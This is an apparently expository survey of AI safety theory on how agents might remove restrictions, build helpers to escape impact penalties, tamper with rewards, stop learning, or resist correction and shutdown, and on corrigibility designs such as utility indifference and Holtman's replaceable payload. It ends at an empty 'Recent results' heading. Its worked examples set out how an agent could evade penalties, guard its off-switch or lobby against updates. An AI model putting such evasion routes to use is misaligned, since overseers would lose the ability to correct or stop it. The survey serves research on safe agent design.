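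An agent can't enlarge its set of actions just by rewriting its program. In the policy model of Everitt and colleagues, the agent has the same actions available in the world whichever policy it adopts. The chess agent can become any program that has a name, but it still acts on the world only by typing strings. But a successor may have other actions. For example, a robot on wheels that can assemble parts might build a robot that climbs stairs. A limit on an agent's actions therefore applies to its successors only if the permitted actions can't produce an agent with a larger set of actions.

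### Which limits would an agent pass on?

For the other three places, the answer depends on how the agent judges its successors. A realistic agent foresees how its successors will act.

1. The agent ranks possible successors by the futures they would produce, and it scores those futures by its present function.
2. If the function gives a lower score to futures in which somebody breaks the restriction, a successor that breaks it loses points. The agent then has a reason to prefer successors that keep it.
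3. If the function gives the same score either way, an equally capable successor without the restriction can do everything a restricted one can do, and more. It is never worth less, and it is worth more whenever the restriction rules out the best plan.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 0.6 per step by road and could earn 0.8 by cutting across a lawn. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, these futures are worth 6 and 8. The designers install a filter that discards every route across the lawn, but the robot's utility function still counts only deliveries. If removing the filter takes one step without reward, doing so is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. This is more than the 6 from staying on the road, so the robot has a reason to remove the filter. Building a second robot without a filter to take over the deliveries is also worth 7.2, if that takes one step without reward too.

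The designers could instead leave out the filter and subtract 0.5 from the score whenever any robot crosses the lawn. Crossing then yields 0.3 per step, so the robot keeps to the road. It also has no reason to create a successor that crosses. But if the penalty applies only when this robot crosses, a second robot can cross without penalty.

| Form of the restriction | Keep to the road | Cross the lawn itself | Build a second robot that crosses |
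|---|---|---|---|
| Filter in the procedure | 6 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Penalty when any robot crosses | 6 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Penalty when this robot crosses | 6 | 3 | 7.2 |

The penalty also has to be large enough. If it were 0.1 per crossing, the robot would earn 0.7 per step on the lawn and would cross anyway.

An agent with a reason to drop a limit may still keep it, because it makes that decision using its old procedure. If the filter also discards plans for removing the filter, the robot keeps it, even though removal would score higher. The designers then need a filter that detects every such plan, including plans to build another robot. Demski and Garrabrant list among the difficulties of embedded agents that their parts can work against each other, and a filter that blocks a plan the utility function scores highly is a simple case. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) also include creating helpers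 in their argument, as one general way an agent with few actions of its own might gain control of its reward.

A robot's horizon can be limited by its planner or by its value function. If the value function counts gains over ten steps but the planner looks only two steps ahead, a planner that looks further would find plans that score higher under the robot's current value function, so the robot has a reason to lift the limit. If the value function counts only two steps, later gains are worth nothing to the robot, so it has no reason to become more far-sighted.

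An agent that counts only the current step also has little reason to keep its successors short-sighted, because it gives no weight to what they do afterwards. A bonus of 0.01 in the current step would be enough to make it hand over to an agent that plans a century ahead.

### Losing the rules for exploration and learning

Some limits in the procedure compensate for the agent's ignorance. Leike and Hutter's work on priors showed that an agent that maximises expected value may explore too little and stay wrong about its environment. Designers can force it to explore, for instance by making it act randomly in a fixed fraction of cases. Everitt and colleagues point out that such rules typically lower expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring.

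Suppose the chess agent wins 60 per cent of its rounds with the openings it knows. A rule makes it try an unfamiliar opening in one round in ten, and it expects to win only 10 per cent of those. If it thinks it has nothing to learn from them, it expects 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.55 wins per round. Its future is then worth 5.5 with the rule and 6 without it.

The agent may be wrong that it has nothing to learn. Suppose an untried opening might win 80 per cent of the time, and a single round would show whether it does. If it works, the future is worth 8. If it doesn't, the agent has used up a round, and the future is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.5. Trying the opening is worthwhile only if the agent gives it more than a 20 per cent chance of working. At 5 per cent, the agent would rather delete the rule that requires the test than follow it. If the opening does work, the agent has given up an improvement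 from 6 to 8 without ever finding out.

Deleting the rule is the right decision according to the agent's beliefs. The designers added the rule because they didn't trust those beliefs, but the agent's utility function doesn't account for their distrust.

Rules for learning a goal are open to the same objection. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns what people want will have an incentive to stop learning. Suppose a household robot's present function gives 1 for every cup of tea it serves and 0 for coffee. Tomorrow it is due to ask its owner which drink she prefers and replace the function accordingly. It puts the chance that she will say coffee at 40 per cent. By its present function, each later drink is worth 0.6 on average if it asks and 1 if it fixes the function on tea today, so it has a reason not to ask.

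The designers could put the same rule into the utility function, so that the robot gets 1 for each drink that matches what the owner will say tomorrow. Asking is now worth 1 per drink and always serving tea is worth 0.6, so the robot does better by asking. It behaves as the designers intended the first robot to, but has no reason to change itself. It might have a reason to influence the owner's answer, which is now its evidence about the goal.

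Several proposals for keeping agents under control also depend on how the agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning algorithms can be made safely interruptible, so that repeated interruptions don't distort what the agent learns. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this guarantee depends on the algorithm and holds only in the limit, as learning continues indefinitely. According to Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), the approach also requires a description of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. Such a description doesn't fit an agent that can edit its own learning rule.

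Another proposal, by Elliott Thornley, has the agent compare only histories of the same length, so that it won't give anything up to prolong its own operation. This leaves gaps in the agent's preferences, which it may have a reason to fill. *Why Not Subagents?*, an informal forum post, argues that an agent with such gaps can commit itself to more complete preferences and get results that are strictly better by its original ones.

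For example, suppose an agent prefers fresh bread to stale bread and ripe fruit to unripe fruit, but has no preference between any bread and any fruit. It accepts a swap only if it prefers what it would get. A coin toss decides whether it starts with stale bread, which it can swap for ripe fruit, or unripe fruit, which it can swap for fresh bread. It would decline either offer, so it ends up with stale bread or unripe fruit. If it commits before the toss to accept either offer, it ends up with ripe fruit or fresh bread, with the same probabilities, which is better by its original preferences. This is a problem for a safety procedure only if the agent expects offers that pair up in this way and can commit itself.

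### Building a helper under an impact penalty

Some impact penalties measure what one particular agent could do, like the penalty that applied only to the first delivery robot. Such a penalty may not restrict a copy, even though a realistic agent might be expected to pass it on as part of its utility function.

Alexander Turner and colleagues designed a penalty of this kind, attainable utility preservation. The designers choose some auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with the agent's task. For each goal i, let Q_i(s, a) be the most the agent could expect to score on that goal after taking action a in state s, and write ∅ for doing nothing. The penalty for an action adds up

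|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

over all the goals. An agent that can suddenly achieve many more goals has probably gained power, and the penalty is meant to discourage that.

Stuart Armstrong tested this idea in small grid worlds, which he collected in the forum post *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. In the main world, a robot gets a reward of 1 the first time any robot stands on a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button, eight moves away. With γ = 0.9, the robot could score 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 on the auxiliary goal. If it moved one step closer, it could score 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, so that step would be penalized by about 0.05.

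Parts for a second robot lie within reach. While the first robot assembles them, it stays eight moves from the red button, so it could score 0.43 whether it adds a part or does nothing, and the penalty is |0.43 − 0.43| = 0. The first robot programs the second to stand still for two turns and then do whatever serves the blue-button goal. Those two turns give the first robot enough of a head start to reach the red button without interference, so switching the second robot on doesn't change the 0.43 either.

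From then on, the first robot does nothing. The penalty compares the robot's action with doing nothing, so the penalty stays at 0 whatever the helper does to the world.

Designers can extend the comparison several turns ahead by making an assumption about what the first robot will do in the meantime. Armstrong's helper then preserves the first robot's attainable score while the robot acts as assumed, and can stop once the robot acts differently. This strategy fails if the assumption is that the robot will do nothing, because the robot really is doing nothing and the helper can't distinguish the assumed case from the actual one.

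The designers could also compare the present with a world in which the robot had never acted, and penalise the robot whenever it could score more than the original 0.43. The robot can avoid the penalty by taking a winding route of 28 moves to the blue button, which is worth 0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.05. It could instead build a helper, which can go straight there in nine moves. If building the helper takes five turns, this plan is worth 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23, and it beats the winding route as long as building takes fewer than 19 turns. The helper passes close to the red button, but the first robot is still eight moves away, so it cannot score more than 0.43 and incurs no penalty.

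This works only if the first robot gives up control of the helper. If the helper would obey an order to step onto the red button from the neighbouring square, the first robot could score 0.9 by giving the order, and the penalty would be about 0.47. The helper must also not walk across the red button, because the first robot could then raise its auxiliary score just by waiting. Armstrong concludes that the helper is still restricted, but less tightly than the first robot, since it only has to avoid changing the auxiliary score, while the first robot must not become able to change it.

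The agent can also escape the restriction without a helper. If the robot could make itself unable to turn while walking, it could go straight past the red button without ever gaining the ability to reach it sooner. The designers' penalty depends on what the robot could do, so the robot can avoid it by limiting its own abilities.

A natural fix would be to count the helper's abilities too, but that requires a definition of a helper, and Armstrong doubts that anyone can give one. A boulder that the robot sets rolling down the corridor would press the blue button just as well, but asking what the boulder could do if it tried makes no sense.

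Penalties based on the state of the world rather than the agent's abilities are harder to evade. Armstrong found that helpers gave no general way around two such penalties, one based on a long list of facts about the world and the other on which states remain reachable. This held only when the comparison was with a world in which the agent never acted. With a turn-by-turn comparison, helpers could defeat these penalties too.

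These results are constructions in toy worlds with one or two auxiliary goals. More goals make the helper's task harder, because it has to keep the attainable scores for all of them steady at once. Armstrong expects a very capable agent to manage this, since he found ways himself, but he didn't prove that there is always a way. Even so, a single clear failure in a simple world is a serious problem for a safety measure, because the designers can't rely on the agent to overlook it.

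### Turner's replies

Turner accepted that Armstrong had found a real problem. In a comment on the first example, *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, he said that designers should be able to formalise the agent's power cleanly, and likened the flaw to a bad design choice. He also pointed out that the example implicitly enlarges the set of actions, because the robot can send requests to the helper and install programs that respond to the whole history.

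His main repair replaces the auxiliary goals with the agent's own task. An agent may be able to gain power without becoming better at some arbitrary goal, but it can't become better at its task without becoming better at its task. After some further changes, the penalty became

λ · max(0, V(after a) − V(after ∅)) / (V(now) − Q(∅)).

Here V is the most the agent can expect to score on its task from that point on, Q(∅) is what it can expect if it does nothing for one turn and then acts optimally, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The numerator counts only increases in the agent's future ability, not any reward it collects immediately. The denominator keeps the penalty from shrinking when the agent is already so powerful that one turn makes little difference.

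In a grid world with an off-switch, the original version disabled the switch when the penalty weight λ was 1 or less, while the repaired version did so only when λ was 0.125 or less. The repaired version therefore leaves the switch alone under a much weaker penalty. That world contained no helpers, so the test doesn't show whether the repair solves Armstrong's problem.

Armstrong replied that it doesn't. Suppose the robot can finish a helper on turn 5, or on turn 6 if it pauses once. It programs the helper to hold the robot back for one turn if finished on turn 5, and to start work at once if finished on turn 6. Either way, the helper starts work on turn 6, so the robot's prospects are the same whether it builds or pauses, and the penalty is 0. Turner basically agreed that an agent can undermine the measure if it can restrict its own future actions. Several repairs had failed to fix the problem,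 which he took as evidence that it is hard, but not as strong evidence that it is insoluble.

Victoria Krakovna, who helped design the measure of reachable states, objected to the repair for a different reason. An agent whose task is to design viruses might accidentally release one and cause a pandemic. If the pandemic doesn't help the agent design more viruses, the repaired penalty ignores the pandemic, although it would penalise the agent for reading a biology textbook. She also suspected that, depending on λ, the agent would either pursue its task without restraint or do nothing useful.

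### Writing the limit into successors

Designers can explicitly require an agent's successors to keep a restriction. Research on corrigibility, which aims to build agents that accept correction and shutdown, includes this requirement.

Hudson describes a grid world in which a narrowly worded restriction fails even though the agent creates no successors. To reach its target, the agent must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, but a button elsewhere disables such requests. If the designers penalise refusing a request, the agent detours to press the button. If they instead reward accepting one, it goes out of its way to trigger requests.

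Hudson's remedy lets the agent refuse without penalty, so it gains nothing from a wasteful detour. The remedy scores each action by what it would be worth if the agent refused, even when the agent accepts, and adds a small bonus for accepting. The agent receives this score as soon as it chooses and ignores all later scores.

Hudson defines a recursively corrigible goal as one that is corrigible and gives the agent an incentive to create only agents whose goals are also recursively corrigible. An extension of the construction is meant to pass this property on to successors. The definition assumes that the actions that create agents without the property are known, so someone has to identify them. Armstrong's boulder example suggests that this may be difficult.

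*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five utility functions, in decreasing order of weight, for deference to a human, keeping the off-switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and the task. The agent can create others through a "spawn" action, and one theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that it acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. Spawning copies the five functions into every new agent by definition, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent's own motives would lead it to create well-behaved successors. Of the four places for a restriction, the limit on successors is in the set of actions.

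The theorem also applies only to an agent that heavily discounts future rewards. It assumes that each safety margin is larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the first four weights and the maximum weighted task score. The margin for low impact is smaller than the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight because the weights decrease. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, so γ must be below 1/9. For such an agent, a reward two steps ahead counts less than 1/81 as much as an immediate one.

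A successor may lack the copied values if someone alters it or creates it by some other route. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules. The proof takes an arbitrary program and builds an agent that misbehaves if and only if that program halts. A perfect checker would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, but a successor may pass the check and misbehave later.

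### A reward that ends when the box opens

The opposite approach is to make an outside successor useless to the agent. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe an idealised agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. They interact in episodes of fixed length, and the agent maximises only its reward in the current episode. If the operator tries to open the door before the episode ends, the agent gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step, and then the door opens.

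Suppose an episode has ten steps and the agent expects a reward of 0.6 at each, for a total of 6. If the agent persuades the operator to leave after the third step and build something outside, the episode ends and the agent gets 1.8. Whatever the operator builds comes too late to add to this reward, so the agent has no use for a helper or for power beyond the room.

This conclusion depends on the agent believing that its rewards are final once the episode ends. Cohen and colleagues point out that it might instead adopt a hypothesis like the proximal model, in which its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory. An outside process could later change that number, so the agent would again have a reason to influence events outside.

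They therefore designed a prior that makes such hypotheses less probable. Each hypothesis is a program with limited memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Every extra cell of memory it needs during the episode multiplies its prior weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. A program that models only the room during an episode can leave the outside world frozen until the episode ends. A program in which the agent's present reward depends on outside consequences of its present actions should need more memory, so it starts with less weight.

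The agent plans using its single most probable hypothesis. A hypothesis is benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in the same episode have caused. Their Theorem 5 shows that as β approaches 0, the probability that the agent uses only benign hypotheses from some episode onwards approaches 1. A separate theorem shows that the agent's reward eventually becomes at least as high as that of a human mentor, who chooses the actions in exploratory episodes.

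The safety theorem makes several assumptions:

- The true environment is among the hypotheses, which makes the agent far too demanding to run.
- Every sufficiently accurate hypothesis that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the agent.

The physical argument also requires a room that lets no information out while the door is closed. The assumption about memory seems the most doubtful. Cohen and colleagues support it with evidence that successful learning programs use more memory in larger environments, but this evidence is only loosely relevant. A very small β also means the agent needs much more evidence before it becomes accurate. If the true hypothesis needs 50 more cells than a crude one, it starts at a disadvantage of about 10¹⁵ to 1 when β is 0.5, and 10⁵⁰ to 1 when β is 0.1.

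The theorem doesn't give the number of episodes that must pass before the agent is safe. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans, but their argument for this is informal. They accept that the agent will give answers that convince the operator, whether or not the answers are correct, and that it might try to get reward by threatening harm in the outside world. They doubt the threat would be credible, since the operator could choose to do nothing after leaving.

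The boxed agent's restriction doesn't carry over to agents built from its answers. If an operator later used those answers to build an unrestricted agent, the boxed agent's reward for the episode wouldn't change. It therefore has no reason to seek or prevent such a successor, so the people outside decide what to build.

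## Which designs remove the motive to tamper, and what do they cost?

Theorists have proposed several ways to build an agent that gains nothing by tampering, whereas an agent that is only restricted would still tamper if it got the chance. Each design protects against a particular kind of tampering and depends on an assumption that the designers have to make true. Some designs produce an agent that won't let anybody correct its goals.

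### Scoring a model of the world

Agents that use the delusion box do so because they score their input. Hibbard proposed that an agent should instead score its own model of the world. The agent first looks for the program q that best explains its history h, giving extra weight to short programs. It then works out what this program implies about the parts of the world it can't see, and scores those:

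u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z),

where z is a possible history of the program's internal states. A forged observation doesn't raise this score if the model is accurate, because an accurate model includes the fact that the agent forged it.

The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they write a description, for instance of John Smith and his health, and the agent searches its model for something that fits.

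In the simpler of Hibbard's two small examples, a variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the variable. If it observes the variable, it can match it on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages ¾ × 1 + ¼ × ½ = 0.875. If it forges all its observations, it can only guess, so it averages 0.5.

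The agent therefore won't blind itself permanently. But one unforged observation after each change gives it all the information it needs, so it loses nothing by forging the other three. Hibbard notes that in a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model has no further use for observations. His design removes the gain from forging, but whether the agent has a positive reason to keep observing depends on how unpredictable its world is.

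Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't make a general proof. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, proved a simple general version, which requires the utility function to ignore the part of the world's state that describes the tampering. A function over world states can easily violate this condition, because a sensor's reading is part of that state. For example, an agent whose utility is 1 whenever its sensor reads 1 is effectively a reward maximiser.

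The design also needs an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) responds to this worry by arguing that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, since it may shoot itself if it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. That seems fair, but an accurate model can still contain two things that fit the designers' description, such as John Smith's health and the entry in his medical file. If the agent takes the description to mean the file entry, it gains by editing the file.

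### When people are part of the reward channel

If people decide how well an agent has done, the agent can also raise its score by making those people easier to please. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, considers this problem for an agent that learns to predict its own values. For each past step, the agent calculates the discounted utility that followed and records this value with its observations. It then learns one model to predict both, and picks the action with the highest predicted value. The agent can learn from experience how much more computing power tends to increase this value, so it doesn't have to simulate a more powerful future self, which would be beyond its resources.

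In this design, the agent's utility comes from simulated people who judge how good a stretch of history was. The designers must choose which people to simulate. If the agent uses people's values as they change over time, it gains by changing them. The designers could instead use people's values on a fixed date and occasionally move that date forward. But the agent plans by the values from the date currently in use, so it has a reason to stop the designers from moving it.

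Hibbard's solution uses current values but gives an action a value of 0 if people afterwards judge the same events more favourably. Suppose people before the action would rate the following week at 0.6, and people after it would rate the same week at 0.9. The rise of 0.3 counts as corruption, and the action gets 0 instead of 0.6. The strictest version forbids a rise at any later time, and two milder versions use the average rise or the trend instead.

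This rule compares people before and after an action, but it doesn't establish that the action caused the change. An action that taught somebody to enjoy music would get 0, and so might an action that just happened to precede a change in taste. The rule also applies only to past actions, so the agent has to generalise from them to new ones. Hibbard found it hard to imagine a proof that the agent would generalise correctly, and suggested that designers might have to settle for statistical confidence.

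### Reward as evidence about an unknown goal

Everitt and Hutter's main proposal, value reinforcement learning, keeps the reward channel but gives it a different job. The agent treats reward as evidence about a true utility function, u*, which it doesn't know:

1. The agent takes an action, which leads to a state s.
2. A principal, such as a chess referee, judges the state and sends out the reward u*(s).
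3. If the agent has tampered with its sensor, the tampering may alter this number. The agent sees the result, r.

The agent holds two sets of beliefs. The first, B, predicts the reward the agent will see, and B(r | s) is the probability of seeing reward r in state s, whether or not that reward is genuine. The second, C, assigns a probability to each candidate for u*, and C(r | s) is the total probability of the candidates that score s as r. In an honest state, the reward the agent sees is the principal's score, so B and C should agree. If the agent has jammed its sensor at 1, B(1 | s) = 1, while C is unchanged.

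Everitt and Hutter base a constraint on this difference. The agent may take an action only if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s the action might lead to.

In their example, a chess agent has two candidates for the true utility function:

| Candidate | Probability | Score of a neutral position | Score of a lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

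Without the constraint, the agent does best to lose on purpose and fix its sensor at 1. A reward of 1 after a loss is possible only if losing is good, so the agent becomes certain of the second candidate, which scores the loss as 1, while a neutral position is worth only 0. The agent has created evidence for a goal that is easy to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter show that, in general, the unconstrained agent is equivalent to a reward maximiser.

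The constraint forbids this plan because B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while C assigns it only ⅓. The agent is still allowed to lose honestly, but an honest loss is worth ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, so it prefers the neutral position.

Their Theorem 14 states that for every permitted action a, the agent's value function reduces to

V(a) = Σ_s B(s | a) · Σ_u C(u) · u(s).

The observed reward no longer appears, so the agent can't gain by controlling it. The proof relies on the fact that when B and C agree, the agent's beliefs about u*, averaged over the rewards it might see, equal its current beliefs. The agent can still learn, since the reward it sees will favour one candidate or the other, but it can't arrange in advance which one.

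Some forgeries pass the test. Both candidates give the neutral position a score of 0, so the agent could jam its sensor at 0 there. If the candidates were equally likely, it could install a sensor that swapped 1 and −1 after a loss, and would then learn the wrong goal. It gains nothing from either, and Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent won't tamper with its sensor unless it has a reason to.

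The theorem depends on the assumption that B and C agree in honest states. The designers can calculate C from B if they can identify a few states in which the sensor is certainly honest. In a toy model with twenty states, seven levels of reward and ten candidates, two well-chosen states were enough. The reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor jammed at the maximum. The constrained agent kept to permitted actions, and under most settings these were all honest.

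A real agent's beliefs would never match exactly, so its designers would have to tolerate some difference. In the chess example, if they let the probability of a reward of 1 after a loss exceed its proper value by ε, a loss is worth −⅓ + 2ε. The agent still prefers the neutral position if ε is below 1/6. This margin is comfortable, but the theorem covers only one action followed by one reward, and small permitted biases might add up over a long series. Everitt and Hutter leave both the approximation and the longer series open.

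The designer also needs to choose the candidate functions carefully. If they include the function that scores whatever the sensor reads, every reward, including a forged one, is consistent with that function. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such a function might be harmless if it started with a low enough probability.

### Tracing the causes of reward

These designs all try to stop the agent's score from depending on something the agent can corrupt. In their 2019 paper on reward tampering, revised in 2021, Everitt and colleagues made this strategy explicit with causal influence diagrams, in which an arrow means that one thing can affect another. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. If the designers change the scoring so that no such chain passes through the reward program, the agent has no reason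 to influence the program, however capable it becomes. A chain that does pass through the program shows only that a motive is possible.

An agent can forge its reward by tampering with the reward function or with that function's input. The paper covers the reward function first, and it includes tampering with human feedback in this category because the feedback trains or updates the program that calculates reward.

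The main example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward program mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks. If the agent passes a user standing on one square, the user corrects the program. The agent can also flip the program's settings itself by standing on certain other squares. An ordinary reinforcement learner sets the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

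The first remedy is to score all future events with the current program. Suppose the short path past the user would let the agent deliver one rock per round for ten rounds, and a detour around the user would use up two of those rounds. If the user corrects the agent on the short path, it will deliver only diamonds, which the current program scores as 0. An agent that foresees this values the short path at 0 and the detour at 8, so it avoids the user. It has no motive to change the settings, but it keeps collecting rocks.

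An agent can also plan as if it would always follow its present program. It values the short path at 10, walks past the user and accepts the correction. It doesn't touch the settings either, since that would take time and, by its own calculation, achieve nothing. The ignorant agent in the earlier work on self-modification planned the same way, which made it careless about damaging itself. Here the same assumption makes the agent easy to correct, but it would also let a vandal change its program to reward broken windows. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the program from accidents or to let the user correct it.

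Both results assume that the program affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if other agents can read the program and respond to it, as Alice did when the agent rewrote its goals to make a promise believable. The program must also score the world, not its own future settings. For the agent that foresees changes, the user's corrections must also reveal nothing else about the world. Otherwise the agent might alter the program just to see how the user reacts.

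The second remedy gives the agent a goal it can learn about but can't influence. In one version, the agent treats everything the user says as evidence about a fixed, unknown reward function, much as in value reinforcement learning. Its only reason to influence the user's feedback is to make it more informative. The designers have to specify how people's words and actions relate to what they want, because the agent never observes the true reward and so can't learn this relation from experience. If the designers specify it badly, the agent may dismiss a real correction as uninformative. It may also seek information too aggressively, for instance by interrogating the user.

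In the other version, the agent uses the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. Originally, the household robot scores each drink by whether it matches what its owner will say she wants. In this example, there is a 40 per cent chance that she will say coffee, and the robot makes tea perfectly but spills so much coffee that a wanted cup is worth only 0.7. If it asks her, it expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88 per drink, but if it talks her into saying tea, it gets 1. If it instead scores drinks by what she would have said had it stayed silent in the kitchen, talking her into tea is worth only 0.6, because there is still a 40 per cent chance that she would have said coffee, so the robot asks.

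This requires the robot to learn from her normal behavior what she would have said. It may also ignore a correction she really makes. If the robot calls a doctor who advises her to give up coffee, her new preference might never have arisen in the imagined history, so the robot wouldn't count it.

The agents behave as follows on the grid:

| What the agent scores the future by | What it does | What it collects |
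|---|---|---|
| Whatever the program pays at the time | Changes the settings | Rocks and diamonds |
| The present program, foreseeing changes | Avoids the user and the settings | Rocks |
| The present program, ignoring changes | Takes no account of the user or the settings | Diamonds, once corrected |
| An unknown function, learned from the user | Goes to the user as soon as it can | Diamonds |
| What the program would have become under a harmless policy | Predicts the user's correction | Diamonds |

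These designs don't stop an agent from feeding false information to an unaltered program, for example by taping pictures of diamonds to its camera. One remedy is a reward function that depends on the whole history of actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues show that such a function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, because the function can be defined to reward the agent only while the agent follows that policy. But designers who could write that function could program the policy directly, without rewards.

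The more practical remedy is Hibbard's idea of scoring the agent's beliefs, but the diagrams show a further problem with it. An agent that is 90 per cent sure a door is open might store this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and, after more training, as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward function still reads the first number as the chance that the door is open, it will encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this has a reason to prevent changes to its model, even improvements, whereas one that ignores future changes to its model does not. In both cases, the reward function has to read the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can gain by entering belief states that the function misreads.

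### The problem of correction

The agent that goes on collecting rocks has no motive to tamper, but like any realistic agent with the wrong goal, it resists correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced corrigibility to describe agents that don't resist. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four requirements. A corrigible agent should tolerate or help attempts to alter it or switch it off, avoid manipulating or deceiving its programmers, tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

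A theorem by Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad examines, shows why even the first requirement is difficult. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody will press an agent's shutdown button. The agent can lower this chance to 10 per cent by guarding the button, or raise it to 90 per cent by asking people to press it. Continuing to run is worth 6 by the agent's own goal.

| Value of being shut down | Guard the button | Leave it alone | Ask for shutdown |
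|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 6.1 | 6.5 | 6.9 |

The agent interferes with the button in one direction or the other unless it values the two outcomes exactly equally. Thornley proves this from six assumptions, most of them standard conditions of rational choice. Thorstad singles out the assumption that the agent doesn't care how it has treated the button, only what happens afterwards.

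Thorstad's counterexample is his dog, which picks up something disgusting in the street and drops it when told to. The dog generally prefers to eat the thing, but that doesn't settle what it prefers once it has been told to drop it. An agent might likewise want to continue in general and still prefer to stop when asked. This shows that a corrigible agent is possible in principle. But to build one this way, designers must make the agent care about interference as such, and then define what counts as interference.

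The alternative is to create the tie. In a method called utility indifference, the agent has one utility function for normal operation, U_X, and another for when somebody has pressed the button, U_Y. Pressing the button also adds a compensating amount,

θ = max E[U_X] − max E[U_Y],

which is the best the agent could have expected from normal operation minus the best it can expect from shutting down. In the first row of the table, θ is 6, so being shut down is worth 0 + 6 and the agent has nothing to gain by guarding the button. According to LessWrong's *Utility indifference*, researchers now believe that this version is flawed. The entry's first ground for suspicion is the minus sign, which makes the compensation grow as the agent's prospects under U_Y get worse.

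Even a perfect tie wouldn't satisfy all the requirements, because an agent that doesn't care whether the button works has no reason to repair it. Soares and his co-authors concluded that nobody had yet shown that any proposal met all their requirements.

### A reward function that people can replace

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, extends the idea of compensation from a single button to any number of corrections. The agent has an outer reward function, the container, which never changes. The container refers to an inner function, the payload, which people can replace through an input terminal. At each step the container pays whatever the current payload pays. When somebody replaces the payload, it also adds a balancing term,

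V(old payload) − V(new payload),

where each V is what the agent could expect from that moment on if it pursued that payload forever.

In Holtman's example, an agent runs a car factory and builds ten cars per step. The first payload gives 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people decide they prefer electric cars and upload a payload that gives −2 for each petrol car. With γ = 0.9, the old payload is worth 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200 to the agent and the new one is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Without a balancing term, the agent loses 100 through the update and has a reason to delay it. With the term, it receives 100 at the update and can expect another 100 afterwards, so it loses nothing.

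In Holtman's simulations, the agent could build one fewer petrol car in a step and use the freed resources to lobby people to postpone the update. Without the balancing term, it lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect, and if its lobbying was effective enough, the update never happened. With the term, it never lobbied in this example.

Holtman proved that an agent with this design always chooses the action that would be best if the present payload lasted forever, and that it is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals. The first property requires a working terminal. The second also requires that the signal inside the agent's computer affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions.

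The first property has a drawback, which Holtman calls bureaucratic blindness. In another simulation, the agent could stop production for one step and install machinery that would raise its output from ten petrol cars to sixteen. When the only chance to do this came at the sixth step, just before the update, the agent took it and never used the machinery. It had an accurate model of the coming update, but its reward function made it act as if the update would never happen. Holtman compares this to an agency that keeps awarding grants under a policy until the day the policy ends, although everybody there knows the policy has failed. The agent also neglected the machinery for electric cars, which broke down soon after the update. The designers can prevent this neglect by rewarding maintenance in the first payload, but they have to think of it beforehand.

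The design doesn't always remove the motive to lobby. In another version of the example, if the update seems to have no effect, people eventually storm the factory and disable the petrol machinery. With the balancing term, the real agent obeys the update, so the attack never happens. But it chooses its actions as though the old payload would last forever, and an agent that kept building petrol cars would want to postpone the update to delay the attack that follows. The real agent therefore lobbied when its lobbying power was moderate, but not when it was very weak or very strong.

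An agent that is indifferent to the terminal's signals might still dismantle the terminal for spare parts, or build other agents that have no terminal. Holtman, probably rightly, presents the design as one layer of safety among several. Designers can't build a sensor that reliably detects when an agent is manipulating people, but this design doesn't need one.

### Recent results

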